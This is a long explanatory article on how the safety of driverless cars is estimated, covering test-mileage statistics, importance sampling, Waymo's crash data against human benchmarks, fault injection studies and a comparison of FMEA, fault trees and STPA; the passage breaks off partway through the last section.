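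Counting something more common than deaths would reduce the number of test miles needed. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, posted to a system safety mailing list in reply to the RAND study, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes, which would take only about a million miles. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal when no one is driving. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the share of crashes that kill someone stays about the same. A car that almost never has minor collisions but sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian at high speed could have fewer crashes than human drivers but cause more deaths.

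Developers also count disengagements, in which a human test driver takes over from the software. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and found that the models' forecasts could help teams plan their tests. Disengagements are poor evidence of safety, though, because the rate can also fall when test drivers come to trust the software more.

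### Making rare events more common

Random testing in a simulator has the same problem as road testing. If a run fails with probability f, and a team makes n runs, the estimate of f has a typical relative error of about

relative error ≈ 1 ÷ √(f × n)

To estimate the failure rate with a relative error of 10%, the team has to observe about 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, that takes about 100 million runs.

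Importance sampling reduces this number. The team draws its test situations from a distribution q, in which dangerous situations are common, instead of the real distribution p. It then weights each failure by how much less likely the situation is in reality:

estimated failure probability = (sum of p(x) ÷ q(x) over all runs x that fail) ÷ n

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in one drive out of 10,000, and the car hits one such pedestrian in 100. The true failure probability is one in a million. The team now makes a pedestrian step out in half of its runs. In 20,000 runs there are 10,000 such pedestrians and about 100 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

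100 × 0.0002 ÷ 20,000 = 0.000001

This is the correct answer, with an error of about 10%, from 5,000 times fewer runs.

The method works well only if the team knows which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes whenever a lorry drops its load, which happens in one drive in a million. The true failure probability is now two in a million. The team didn't think of lorries, so lorries drop their loads only at the natural rate in the half of the runs without a pedestrian. The chance of this happening at least once in 20,000 runs is about 1%. The team will almost certainly report half the true failure probability and still calculate an error of about 10%.

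### Traffic that learns to be dangerous

Choosing q by hand is hard in traffic because danger can arise from any combination of manoeuvres by several cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose q.

The method starts with a model of ordinary traffic, based on recordings of real drivers, which gives the probability p of each manoeuvre by the surrounding cars. These cars follow the model most of the time, but at critical moments a neural network raises the probability that one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in sharply. The altered probability of each manoeuvre is q. The computer weights any crash by the product of the ratios p ÷ q over all the altered moments in that run.

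Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, works poorly for this task because nearly every moment in traffic is harmless and provides no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed the harmless moments from the training data and connected the critical ones. The networks that decide on manoeuvres learned only from safety-critical data, according to the University of Michigan's engineering news service (Michigan Engineering, 2023).

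The researchers used the method to test a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, among virtual cars on a motorway test track and an urban one. They report a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. Dividing 275 million miles by these factors gives 275,000 and 2,750 miles, but this is only a rough sense of scale. The factors don't carry over directly because the researchers estimated rates of crashes in general, and estimating a rate of deaths would also require a model of injuries.

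The weighting corrects for the extra danger that the network adds, but not for errors in the traffic model. If real drivers cut in sharply twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes of this kind will be about half the true rate. The recordings also need to contain enough near misses to show how people behave in them, and near misses are as rare in recordings as on the road. Since the other cars were virtual, the track tests also provide little evidence of whether the car's sensors would have detected them. The method is therefore a faster way to calculate the crash rate in modelled traffic, which may differ from the rate in real traffic.

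*TeraSim* (2025) tested Autoware's planning software in about 6,000 simulated drives and recorded 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, which it describes as about 2,000 times the human rate. The software received the exact positions of everything around it, so faulty perception can't explain the crashes. Either the planner is very bad or the simulated traffic is harder to drive in than real traffic, and the crash rate alone doesn't show which.

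### Counting earlier evidence

The RAND formula does not use what engineers have already learned about the car from design analysis and simulation before its first mile. Bayesian inference can take this evidence into account. Before the road test, the team assigns a probability to each possible failure rate (the prior), then updates these probabilities with the results.

No one can justify a complete prior, yet when there are few or no failures the result depends heavily on the prior's exact shape. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) therefore use conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The team states only what it can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers". The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit this statement.

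If there are no deaths, the worst case is easy to describe. The 90% belongs to a car that only just meets the goal of being a hundred times safer. The other 10% belongs to a car that is only just worse than human drivers, because this is the kind of bad car that a road test has most difficulty exposing. The odds in favour of the good car start at 9 to 1. Over 69 million miles, the good car has a 99% chance of causing no deaths and the bad one a 47% chance. If no one dies, the odds become

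9 × 0.99 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 19 to 1

which is 95% confidence. In general, for a prior confidence B that the car meets its goal G, and a limit R that the team wants to prove,

n = ln[C × (1 − B) ÷ ((1 − C) × B)] ÷ (R − G)

The first and third mileages in the table come from Zhao and colleagues, and the other two from this formula.

| Confidence before the road test that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
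|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong earlier evidence cuts the distance to a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, while weak evidence increases it. As the last row shows, a team that is already 95% confident doesn't need to drive at all, and a team that starts at 90% needs the road test only for the last five percentage points. The saving therefore depends on whether anyone can justify 90% confidence, before the road test, that a new car is a hundred times safer than human drivers.

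Zhao and colleagues suggest basing confidence in a car's safety before road testing on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car when something goes wrong. Engineers can verify these subsystems by conventional methods because they don't have to rely on machine learning. They could also check how often similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be free of dangerous faults, but there are few such systems for driverless cars. A stopping system also has to detect that something is wrong, which is difficult if the car's cameras have missed a pedestrian.

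With 90% prior confidence, one death raises the distance the method requires from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, according to a calculation using the paper's theorem. RAND's approach requires 435 million miles after one death. The prior in this example allows for a car that causes only one death in a million billion miles, a limit set by failures such as a burst tyre. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so in the worst case a single death is strong evidence against the team's original belief.

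Conservative inference can also carry evidence from one software version to the next, or from one city to another. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the team is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more miles. If it is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million, and at 80%, another 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the team's 90% confidence applied only to that version.

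Also, no amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the original goal. For less demanding systems, however, the required mileage is manageable. If a farm vehicle is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, a team with strong earlier evidence needs fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure, and RAND's approach requires two to three times as many.

### Waymo's road record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of the 275 million in the RAND calculation. Waymo publishes its crashes over these miles alongside a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance. The benchmark comes from police records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. It excludes motorways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.

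The table compares Waymo's crash counts with those the benchmark predicts. The counts are calculated from the published differences. The 95% intervals are approximate because they don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Difference (95% interval) | Miles without such a crash that would prove a rate below the human one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer (79–85%) | 0.8 million |
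| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer (77–85%) | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer (85–99%) | 14 million |
| Death | Not published separately | About 6 | Unknown | 136 million |

Waymo has driven enough miles to support a conclusion about the first three outcomes. Even if the benchmark for serious injuries were five times too high, human drivers would have had about 12 such crashes, and Waymo's three would still be significantly fewer. However, Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and leaves a crash out of this category if it can't obtain the report in time, so the true number could be higher than three.

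Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in deaths. The estimate of six fatal crashes for human drivers comes from another study of the cities where Waymo drives, which found a human rate of about 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. (RAND's 1.09 is for deaths on all US roads.) Any fatal Waymo crashes are included in the three serious ones, but Waymo doesn't publish how many were fatal. The difference from six would be statistically significant if none were, but not if two were, because human drivers would have a 6% chance of having two or fewer by luck.

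The reduction in injuries has been stable as Waymo's mileage has grown. In a 2024 paper, Waymo's researchers reported 80% fewer crashes with injuries after 7.1 million miles. After 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. In the latest figures, Waymo had 15 such collisions with injuries, compared with an expected 404. The smallest reduction is in rear-end collisions, where Waymo had 88 compared with an expected 169.

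These figures combine all the software versions Waymo has used. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each, and it approves new releases by other methods. A single version could still accumulate enough miles to measure some outcomes. The fleet drives millions of miles a week, so injury rates could reveal a dangerous update within weeks. A change in the rate of fatal crashes would take far longer to detect.

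### Disputes about the human benchmark

The comparison depends as much on the human crash rate as on Waymo's, and the human rate is sometimes given in the wrong unit. US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. *TeraSim*'s human rate of 1.86 per million miles appears to count crashes. If so, Autoware's rate was closer to 1,300 times the human rate than to 2,000 times.

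A harder problem is that companies must report very minor contacts, while people often don't report real crashes. To deal with this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of every reported crash for *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash, and considered 78% of 736 crashes too minor to report.

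The comparison covers 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Crashes with non-fatal injuries were 81% less frequent (68% to 89%). There were no fatal crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over the same distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none. For cyclists, Waymo's crash rate was 19% higher than the human rate, but this is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher.

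Almost all the uncertainty in comparing Waymo's crash rate with the human rate comes from the smaller group, Waymo's, and 64 crashes are enough to put the whole interval for the overall rate far below the human rate. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that the sample is too small, with 89 Waymo crashes (including those with a supervising driver) compared with millions of human ones. That objection is wrong for the overall rate, but it does apply to cyclists and to individual cities, such as Austin, where Waymo had two crashes.

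Waymo's estimated crash reduction in San Francisco varies widely with the choice of benchmark. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in crashes with injuries there, the largest among its three biggest markets. Teoh and colleagues found a 35% reduction in all crashes in the city, the smallest among the same three markets. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may explain the low figure.

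The human injury rates also differ. The table compares the two sources after raising the IIHS rates by 47%, because Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

| City | IIHS human rate per million miles | With the correction | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

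The two human benchmarks agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high as IIHS's, probably because IIHS used the whole urban area while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. Waymo's method makes the comparison fairer if the adjustment is accurate. Waymo's rate of 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles is 90% below its own benchmark but 64% below the corrected IIHS rate, so the size of its advantage in San Francisco is uncertain.

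Critics also object to comparing the cars with an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept this average as a measure of real driving, but point out that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Nobody publishes how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so a crash rate for them isn't available. The age of the cars seems to matter less. Waymo's site describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

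Another possible bias is that driverless taxis are often empty. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 had no one inside. This probably explains only a small part of the lower injury rate, because airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in crashes in which an airbag opened is also 82%.

The results can't be applied to other companies, since only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage data because it compares each crash type's share of all crashes, for every company that files reports. Its results are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. But the method can't measure how often a company's cars crash, because ten times as many crashes of every type would leave the shares unchanged.

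## Random and guided fault injection in driving software

Sensors and computers rarely fail during a test drive, so even a road record as long as Waymo's may contain few examples of how a car responds to such failures. Fault injection causes them deliberately. Most single faults in driving software are harmless, so random injection is slow to find dangerous ones. Guided search can find them hundreds of times faster, but its results don't show how often they would cause accidents.

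### One injection, step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know what happens if a car briefly loses sight of a pedestrian.

1. Choose a fault model, meaning the kind of fault. Common choices are a flipped bit in a processor, a sensor stuck at one value, a delayed message and a wrong perception. Here the fault is a missing pedestrian.
2. Choose a place. The tester deletes the pedestrian from the list of objects that the perception software sends to the planner.
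3. Choose a time and a duration. The deletion starts when the pedestrian is 20 metres away and lasts half a second.
4. Run the simulation with the fault and again without it, keeping everything else the same.
5. Classify the outcome. The fault is masked if the two runs barely differ, degraded if the car brakes late but keeps a safe distance, and hazardous if it hits or nearly hits the pedestrian.

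Without the fault-free run, the tester might blame the fault for a crash that would have happened anyway.

Faults can be injected at almost any level of the system. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) alters the perception software's output, such as the distance to the car ahead. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) corrupts high-level commands, for example by making the car skip a checkpoint on its route.

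### The number of possible faults

Consider a ten-minute drive with 36,000 time steps, in software with 100 variables that can each take 10 faulty values:

100 × 10 × 36,000 = 36,000,000 single faults

Injecting each of these faults once, at one minute per run, would take about 68 years of computing time. There are about 650 trillion pairs of them.

Running 36,000 tests covers 0.1% of the single faults. If the fault model allowed only one faulty value of one variable, the same number of runs would cover 100%. Ebert and Weyrich gave fault injection a minus for coverage, which therefore makes sense only when the list of faults is long.

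The team can estimate what share of all the listed faults is hazardous by testing a random 0.1% of them. If it uses all 36,000 runs on one variable, it learns nothing about the other 99.

### How a Bayesian network picks faults

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested the driving systems NVIDIA DriveAV and Baidu Apollo 3.0 in simulation. Their tool can inject faults at random or select them using a Bayesian network, which models how the probable value of each variable depends on others. The network's links follow the flow of data through the driving software, and the researchers trained it on both normal drives and drives with random faults.

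The network looks for moments when a fault would use up the car's safety margin:

safety margin = distance the car can travel without a collision − distance it needs to stop

The tool first records a drive without faults. For each moment of the drive, it sets one variable in the network to a faulty value, predicts the car's speed and direction one step later, and calculates the new margin. If a positive margin would fall to zero or below, the tool adds the fault to a list. It then runs only the listed faults in the full simulator.

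In one example, a self-driving car is on a motorway at 33.5 metres per second when another car cuts in and reduces its margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault at that moment raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the self-driving car crashes. The same fault a few seconds earlier would probably have done no harm.

The guided experiment used three city drives with Apollo. Each had 2,400 camera frames and 41 types of fault, which makes 98,400 possible faults per drive. At nine minutes a run, simulating them all would have taken 615 days per drive. The network picked 561 faults in under four hours, and simulating these took about 54 more hours. Of the 561, 460 (82%) were hazardous, meaning the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane.

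All the hazardous faults fell in 68 of the 7,200 frames, typically when the car first detected a pedestrian, began to brake or was in a bend. On one of the three drives, the other vehicles stayed out of the car's lane and the network found no critical faults.

### How much faster guided search is

Jha and colleagues also made about 5,000 random injections over several weeks and found no hazards. They report that the Bayesian network made the search 3,690 times faster, based on dividing 615 days by four hours. The 615 days cover an exhaustive search of one drive, while the four hours cover selecting faults for three drives and exclude 54 hours of simulation. An exhaustive search of all three drives would take about 760 times as long as the full 58 hours, which still exclude the time spent collecting training data.

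The comparison with random injection isn't like for like either. Finding no hazards in 5,000 random injections suggests that fewer than 0.06% of such faults are hazardous, by the same reasoning as for road miles without a death. But the 460 hazardous faults make up 0.16% of the 295,200 possible faults on the three Apollo drives, so a random sample of 5,000 from that list should have contained about eight.

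The random injections therefore probably came mostly from a different, milder set of faults than the guided ones. They included 2,400 bit flips in the graphics processor running NVIDIA's system, while the guided faults set Apollo's variables to extreme values such as full throttle.

Comparing the two methods on the same list is fairer. A guided injection had an 82% chance of revealing a hazard, while a random one from the Apollo list would have had at least a 0.16% chance. Guided search was therefore at most about 500 times as efficient per run. The advantage is smaller if the network missed many hazardous faults, because random injection would then have found more.

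Guided injection has also helped in chip security. In *InjectV* (2026), it produced 48 security violations, compared with two from the same number of random injections. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) applies guidance to openpilot, a driver assistance system. The method searches the 100 most critical weights of openpilot's neural network for the bits to flip, and separately looks for the most critical of the 6,000 time steps in a one-minute run.

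### Why most random faults do no harm

About 91% of the 2,400 bit flips had no visible effect on the car's commands. Another 1.9% changed the commands without any warning, but none of these led to a hazard.

One reason is that a single wrong value usually lasted only about 0.13 seconds, because the simulated cars received new sensor data 7.5 times a second. If a fault adds 3 metres per second squared of acceleration for that long, the car speeds up by only 0.4 metres per second, which the software can correct by braking.

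The software also has a good deal of redundancy. It combines data from several sensors, tracks objects from one frame to the next and smooths sudden changes in commands. At most moments the car has room to spare, so even a wrong command that reaches the brakes or steering may do no harm.

The remaining 7.35% of the bit flips, roughly 176, made the driving software crash or freeze. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle these cases, but they didn't test any. Their finding that no bit flip was hazardous therefore depends on those backups working, since a driving program that froze on a motorway would otherwise be very dangerous.

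Faults that last longer are harder to mask. In one run, the researchers corrupted the throttle for 30 frames (about four seconds), and the car compensated by braking. In another, the 30 faulty frames came at a worse moment, and the car couldn't stop in time.

### Sensor faults that persist

A cracked camera lens or a knocked lidar (laser scanner) can affect every frame until somebody repairs it. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected such faults into Apollo's camera and lidar data. They generated 100 traffic scenarios for each type of fault. A genetic algorithm then searched for fault settings, such as the angle of a tilted sensor, that increased the risk of a collision and pushed the car off the path it took without the fault.

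A safety violation counted only if the car behaved safely in the same scenario without the fault. Violations included collisions, blocking other traffic, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination.

| Fault | Average number of violations with the camera | Average number of violations with the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95 |
| Sensor shifted | 0.6 | 90.6 |
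| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | – |
| Broken lens | 34.2 | – |
| Some laser beams lost | – | 60.8 |

Combining sensors protected Apollo from a misaligned camera but not from a misaligned lidar, because the car relies on the lidar to measure distances. Jha and colleagues had found that perception was more resilient to bit flips than the other parts of the software, partly because one sensor can make up for another. The two results are compatible, since a bit flip soon disappears while a misaligned lidar gives wrong distances throughout the drive.

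Fault injection also works with real computers. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) describes hardware-in-the-loop tests of driving software. The car completed 97% of overtaking manoeuvres when the control computer lost 1% of the camera frames, but only 55% when it lost 10%. The success rate for following another car fell only from almost 100% to 94%.

In the same set-up, bit flips in the control software did more harm than bit flips in perception. Errors in control go almost directly to the brakes and steering, so few later stages could mask them. This fits Jha and colleagues' results, in which the throttle command and the input to the controller together accounted for 42% of the critical faults.

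*FaultGene* itself uses a language model to write the test scenarios. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that this cuts preparation from 12 hours per type of fault to 10 minutes, a factor of 72. A whole campaign gains much less because each run still takes 12 minutes:

by hand: 1,000 runs × 0.2 hours + 20 fault types × 12 hours = 440 hours

with the language model: 1,000 runs × 0.2 hours + 20 fault types × 1/6 hour ≈ 203 hours

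The campaign is therefore 2.2 times as fast. The estimate leaves out the work of preparing 600 training examples and refining them by comparison with hand-built tests. The generated tests may also be a little too easy in the hardest case, with 10% of frames lost. Cars completed 62% of overtaking manoeuvres in the generated tests and 55% in the hand-built ones.

### Perception errors from any cause

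A pedestrian can be missing from a planner's input because of a dirty lens, a flipped bit or a badly trained neural network, and the planner cannot distinguish these causes. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2026) therefore alters the information that perception sends to the planner, without simulating the cause. It calls these errors hallucinations.

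The experiment consisted of 18,356 simulations, 9,661 of them with fault injection. In each, a self-driving car had to cross a one-way street on which five other cars had the right of way. The table compares the odds of a collision with injection to the odds without it. The collision rates in the last column are estimates calculated from the published regression results.

| Perception error | Odds of a collision compared with no injection (95% interval) | Estimated share of runs with a collision |
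|---|---|---|
| No injection | 1 | 1.3% |
| A car goes undetected | 5.2 (3.9–6.9) | 6.3% |
| A whole region is invisible | 4.9 (3.7–6.5) | 6.0% |
| Directions are wrong | 2.5 (1.9–3.3) | 3.2% |
| A car appears that doesn't exist | 2.2 (1.5–3.2) | 2.8% |
| Information arrives late | 1.8 (1.1–2.8) | 2.3% |
| Distances are wrong | 1.5 (0.7–2.7) | 1.9% |

Missing information was the most dangerous fault, but the details depended heavily on the intersection. Hiding or inventing the first car raised the odds of a collision about sixfold, while doing the same with the third car reduced them to a quarter of what they had been. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Nascimento and colleagues tested only one intersection and a simplified planner, so the ranking of faults could be different on another road or with a different planner.

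The estimated collision rates also understate the danger of an actual error. In about half of the runs with injection, the program decided once, at the start, whether an error would occur. The probability of an error ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged about 18%, so roughly four in five of these runs contained no error. Allowing for this, about one in five runs with an actual error ended in a collision, compared with about one in 80 runs without injection.

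The results for the closest distance between cars are harder to believe. The average was 8.62 metres without injection and 1.73 metres shorter in runs where injection was decided once, at the start. Only 18% of those runs had an error, so if the errors alone caused the drop, the average in the runs with errors would have had to fall by 9.5 metres, more than the original distance. Something else must have differed between runs with injection switched on and runs without it. This also makes the comparison of collision odds less certain, although it should affect the ranking of the six errors less. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many errors actually occurred.

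### Finding hazards and estimating their frequency

Guided search deliberately picks the worst faults, so its success rate says nothing about how likely an average fault is to cause a hazard. The rate of hazards in use is

hazards per hour = faults per hour × share of faults that are hazardous

Suppose a car has one fault from the Apollo list every 1,000 hours, and each fault on the list is equally likely. If 0.16% of the faults are hazardous, there will be one hazard in about 640,000 hours. Using the guided search's 82% instead would wrongly give one in about 1,200 hours.

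Tian and colleagues' algorithm searched for the most harmful angles at which to tilt the lidar, so the 95 violations it found likewise don't mean that 95% of drives with a tilted lidar would go wrong. Small tilts may be much more common on the road and much less dangerous.

Importance sampling can correct for testing dangerous cases more often, but only if every fault that could cause a hazard has a known, non-zero chance of being picked. Jha and colleagues' network never picks a fault that it predicts to be harmless, so the estimate leaves out any hazardous faults that the network misclassifies as harmless.

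Simulating a random sample of the rejected faults would help estimate how many hazardous ones the network missed. If the team simulated 3,000 and found no hazards, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the rejected faults were hazardous. But the network rejected almost 295,000 faults, so it could still have missed up to 295 hazardous ones, compared with the 460 it found. At nine minutes a run, the check would take about 19 days of computing, far longer than the guided search.

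### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Researchers usually choose faults that are easy to inject. Jha and colleagues assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory, so their bit flips represent only faults in the unprotected parts of the processor. They limited some injected values to half or double the correct one because the software might detect a larger error. Injected faults can imitate the effects of some programming mistakes, but not the conditions that trigger them. For example, the ArduPilot parachute bug appeared only after a particular command, and flipping a bit at a random moment wouldn't reproduce that condition.

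Tian and colleagues repeated simulated violations with a real car running Apollo and reproduced more than 60% of them. This suggests that the simulated faults often have realistic effects, but it doesn't show how often such faults occur on the road or which settings are typical.

Real errors also tend to depend on the surroundings. Heavy rain can blur the camera, disturb the lidar and make the road slippery at the same time. A random injector that treats each fault as independent rarely produces this combination, even though it may be more common than many single faults. Tian and colleagues therefore also tested some combinations with a common cause, such as rain or snow on both sensors.

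According to Nascimento and colleagues, some researchers already use recorded data to build statistical models of perception errors, including how long the errors last. Injecting errors from such a model would make a test more realistic, and testers could also sample from it at random to estimate how often hazards occur. However, the recordings would have to include enough rare errors, which are the hardest to collect.

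## FMEA, fault trees and STPA on the same systems

Fault injection needs a list of faults, which engineers often draw up by analysing the design. Three methods for this are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis (FTA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The few experiments that compare them suggest that STPA finds somewhat more hazards than the other two, but that FMEA and STPA each miss many that the other finds. An automatic braking system with a camera, a radar and brakes shows how the three methods differ.

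### FMEA: from a part to its effects

Engineers record an FMEA in a worksheet, with a row for each way a part can fail. The row for a blocked camera might contain these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and function | Front camera, which shows pedestrians to the braking software |
| Failure mode | Blocked view |
| Cause | Snow or mud on the lens |
| Effect on the next level | The software receives no pedestrian from the camera |
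| Effect on the car | It brakes late, or not at all if the radar also misses the pedestrian |
| Detection | The software checks the image for contrast and compares it with the radar |
| Countermeasure | Heat the lens, warn the driver and limit the speed |

The effect at one level becomes the failure mode at the next, so "no pedestrian from the camera" would start a new row for the object detection software. Engineers also rate the severity, likelihood and detectability of each failure, and usually multiply the ratings to get a risk number.

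The main limitation is that each row covers only one failure. The worksheet includes the radar but doesn't show how often both sensors miss the same pedestrian.

### FTA: from an accident to its causes

A fault tree starts from the accident, here "no braking for a pedestrian". Engineers repeatedly ask what could cause each event and connect the causes with AND or OR:

no braking = (camera misses AND radar misses) OR brake fails

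They then look for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the accident. This tree has two: both sensors missing the pedestrian, and the brake failing alone.

Suppose each sensor misses one pedestrian in 100 and the brake fails once in 100,000 attempts. If these events are independent, the probability of not braking is about

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.00001 = 0.00011

or one in 9,000 encounters with a pedestrian.

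But heavy rain can blind both sensors at once. If 10% of each sensor's misses come from such a shared cause, the 0.01 splits into a shared part of 0.001 and a separate part of 0.009. The shared cause is a third cut set, because it disables both sensors by itself:

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0011

The car now fails to brake ten times as often, although neither sensor has become worse on its own. Rain and other shared causes account for over 90% of these failures, so making the brake ten times more reliable would reduce the risk by less than 1%. The team would set the wrong priorities if it assumed that the sensors were independent.

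### STPA: unsafe commands without a failure

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA for systems in which accidents can happen even when every part works. It treats the car as a set of control loops and has four steps.

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is an injured pedestrian, and the hazard is that the car comes closer to a pedestrian than its stopping distance.
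2. Draw the control structure. The braking software sends commands to the brakes, and the sensors report back on the car and its surroundings.
3. Find the unsafe control actions by asking four questions about each command.
4. Work out the scenarios that could lead to each unsafe control action.

For the command to brake, the third step might give these answers:

| Question | Unsafe control action |
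|---|---|
| What if the command doesn't come? | The car doesn't brake for a pedestrian who is crossing |
| What if it comes when it shouldn't? | The car brakes hard for a plastic bag with a lorry close behind |
| What if it comes too early, too late or out of order? | The car starts braking when it can no longer stop in time |
| What if it stops too soon or lasts too long? | The car releases the brakes when the pedestrian is too close for the camera to see |

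In the fourth step, analysts would ask why the car might brake too late. Suppose a person is pushing a bicycle across the road, and the software classifies the object first as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, then as unknown. The software starts a new track whenever the class changes, and it needs half a second of tracking to predict where an object is going. If the class changes every 0.4 seconds, the prediction is never ready. Three changes take 1.2 seconds, and a car at 54 km/h travels 18 metres in that time.

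Nothing has failed in this scenario. The sensors detected the object, the software followed its specification and the brakes would have worked. A possible remedy is to keep an object's track when its class changes.

*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues, 2021) applies STPA to an emergency braking system with radar, cameras and lidar. It defines five safety constraints, including one that the car must brake within a set time when an object ahead is within a set distance. It derives 21 unsafe control actions and 15 hazard scenarios from these constraints, then combines the hazard scenarios with known sensor attacks to produce 102 attack scenarios for simulation.

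The lists can grow quickly. A system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions. The fourth step distinguishes four kinds of scenario, so those 80 actions can lead to up to 320 scenarios.

### Students using all three methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared the methods with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They divided the students at random into three groups of seven and gave them three systems to analyse: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and a collision warning system for aircraft. Each group used each method once and analysed each system once. They had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis.

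The groups had to derive safety requirements for the software. The table gives the averages, and its last row is calculated from the others.

| Measure | FTA | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |
| Share of all reported requirements per hour | 16% | 21% | 23% |

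All three differences in effectiveness were statistically significant (p = 0.001 for STPA against FTA, 0.021 for STPA against FMEA and 0.044 for FMEA against FTA). STPA also took significantly longer than FTA and FMEA, whose times didn't differ significantly. The students found the methods about equally easy to understand and use.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that FTA and FMEA seem more efficient than STPA, but they measured efficiency only by time taken. If efficiency means results per hour, STPA did slightly better than FMEA and clearly better than FTA. The STPA groups may also have run out of time, since they used an average of 116 of the 120 minutes.

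The first row of the table doesn't show how much each method missed. Its three shares add up to 100%, which is possible only if no two methods led to the same requirement or if the researchers counted duplicates separately. Duplicates are likely because the groups analysed the same systems. If duplicates were counted separately, three methods that each found every requirement would each have a 33% share.

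The evidence is also limited because the 21 participants worked in groups that each submitted one joint report per task, so each average appears to rest on only three reports. Most of the students had little experience of safety analysis, and the researchers don't describe checking whether the reported requirements were correct. The researchers also had some interest in the result because they developed XSTAMPP, a software platform for STPA.

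### Two analysts and one collision avoidance system

More experienced analysts produced a more even result. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) studied a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. Sulaman first analysed it with STPA. Beer, who has 20 years of industry experience, then applied FMEA using the same documents, without seeing Sulaman's results.

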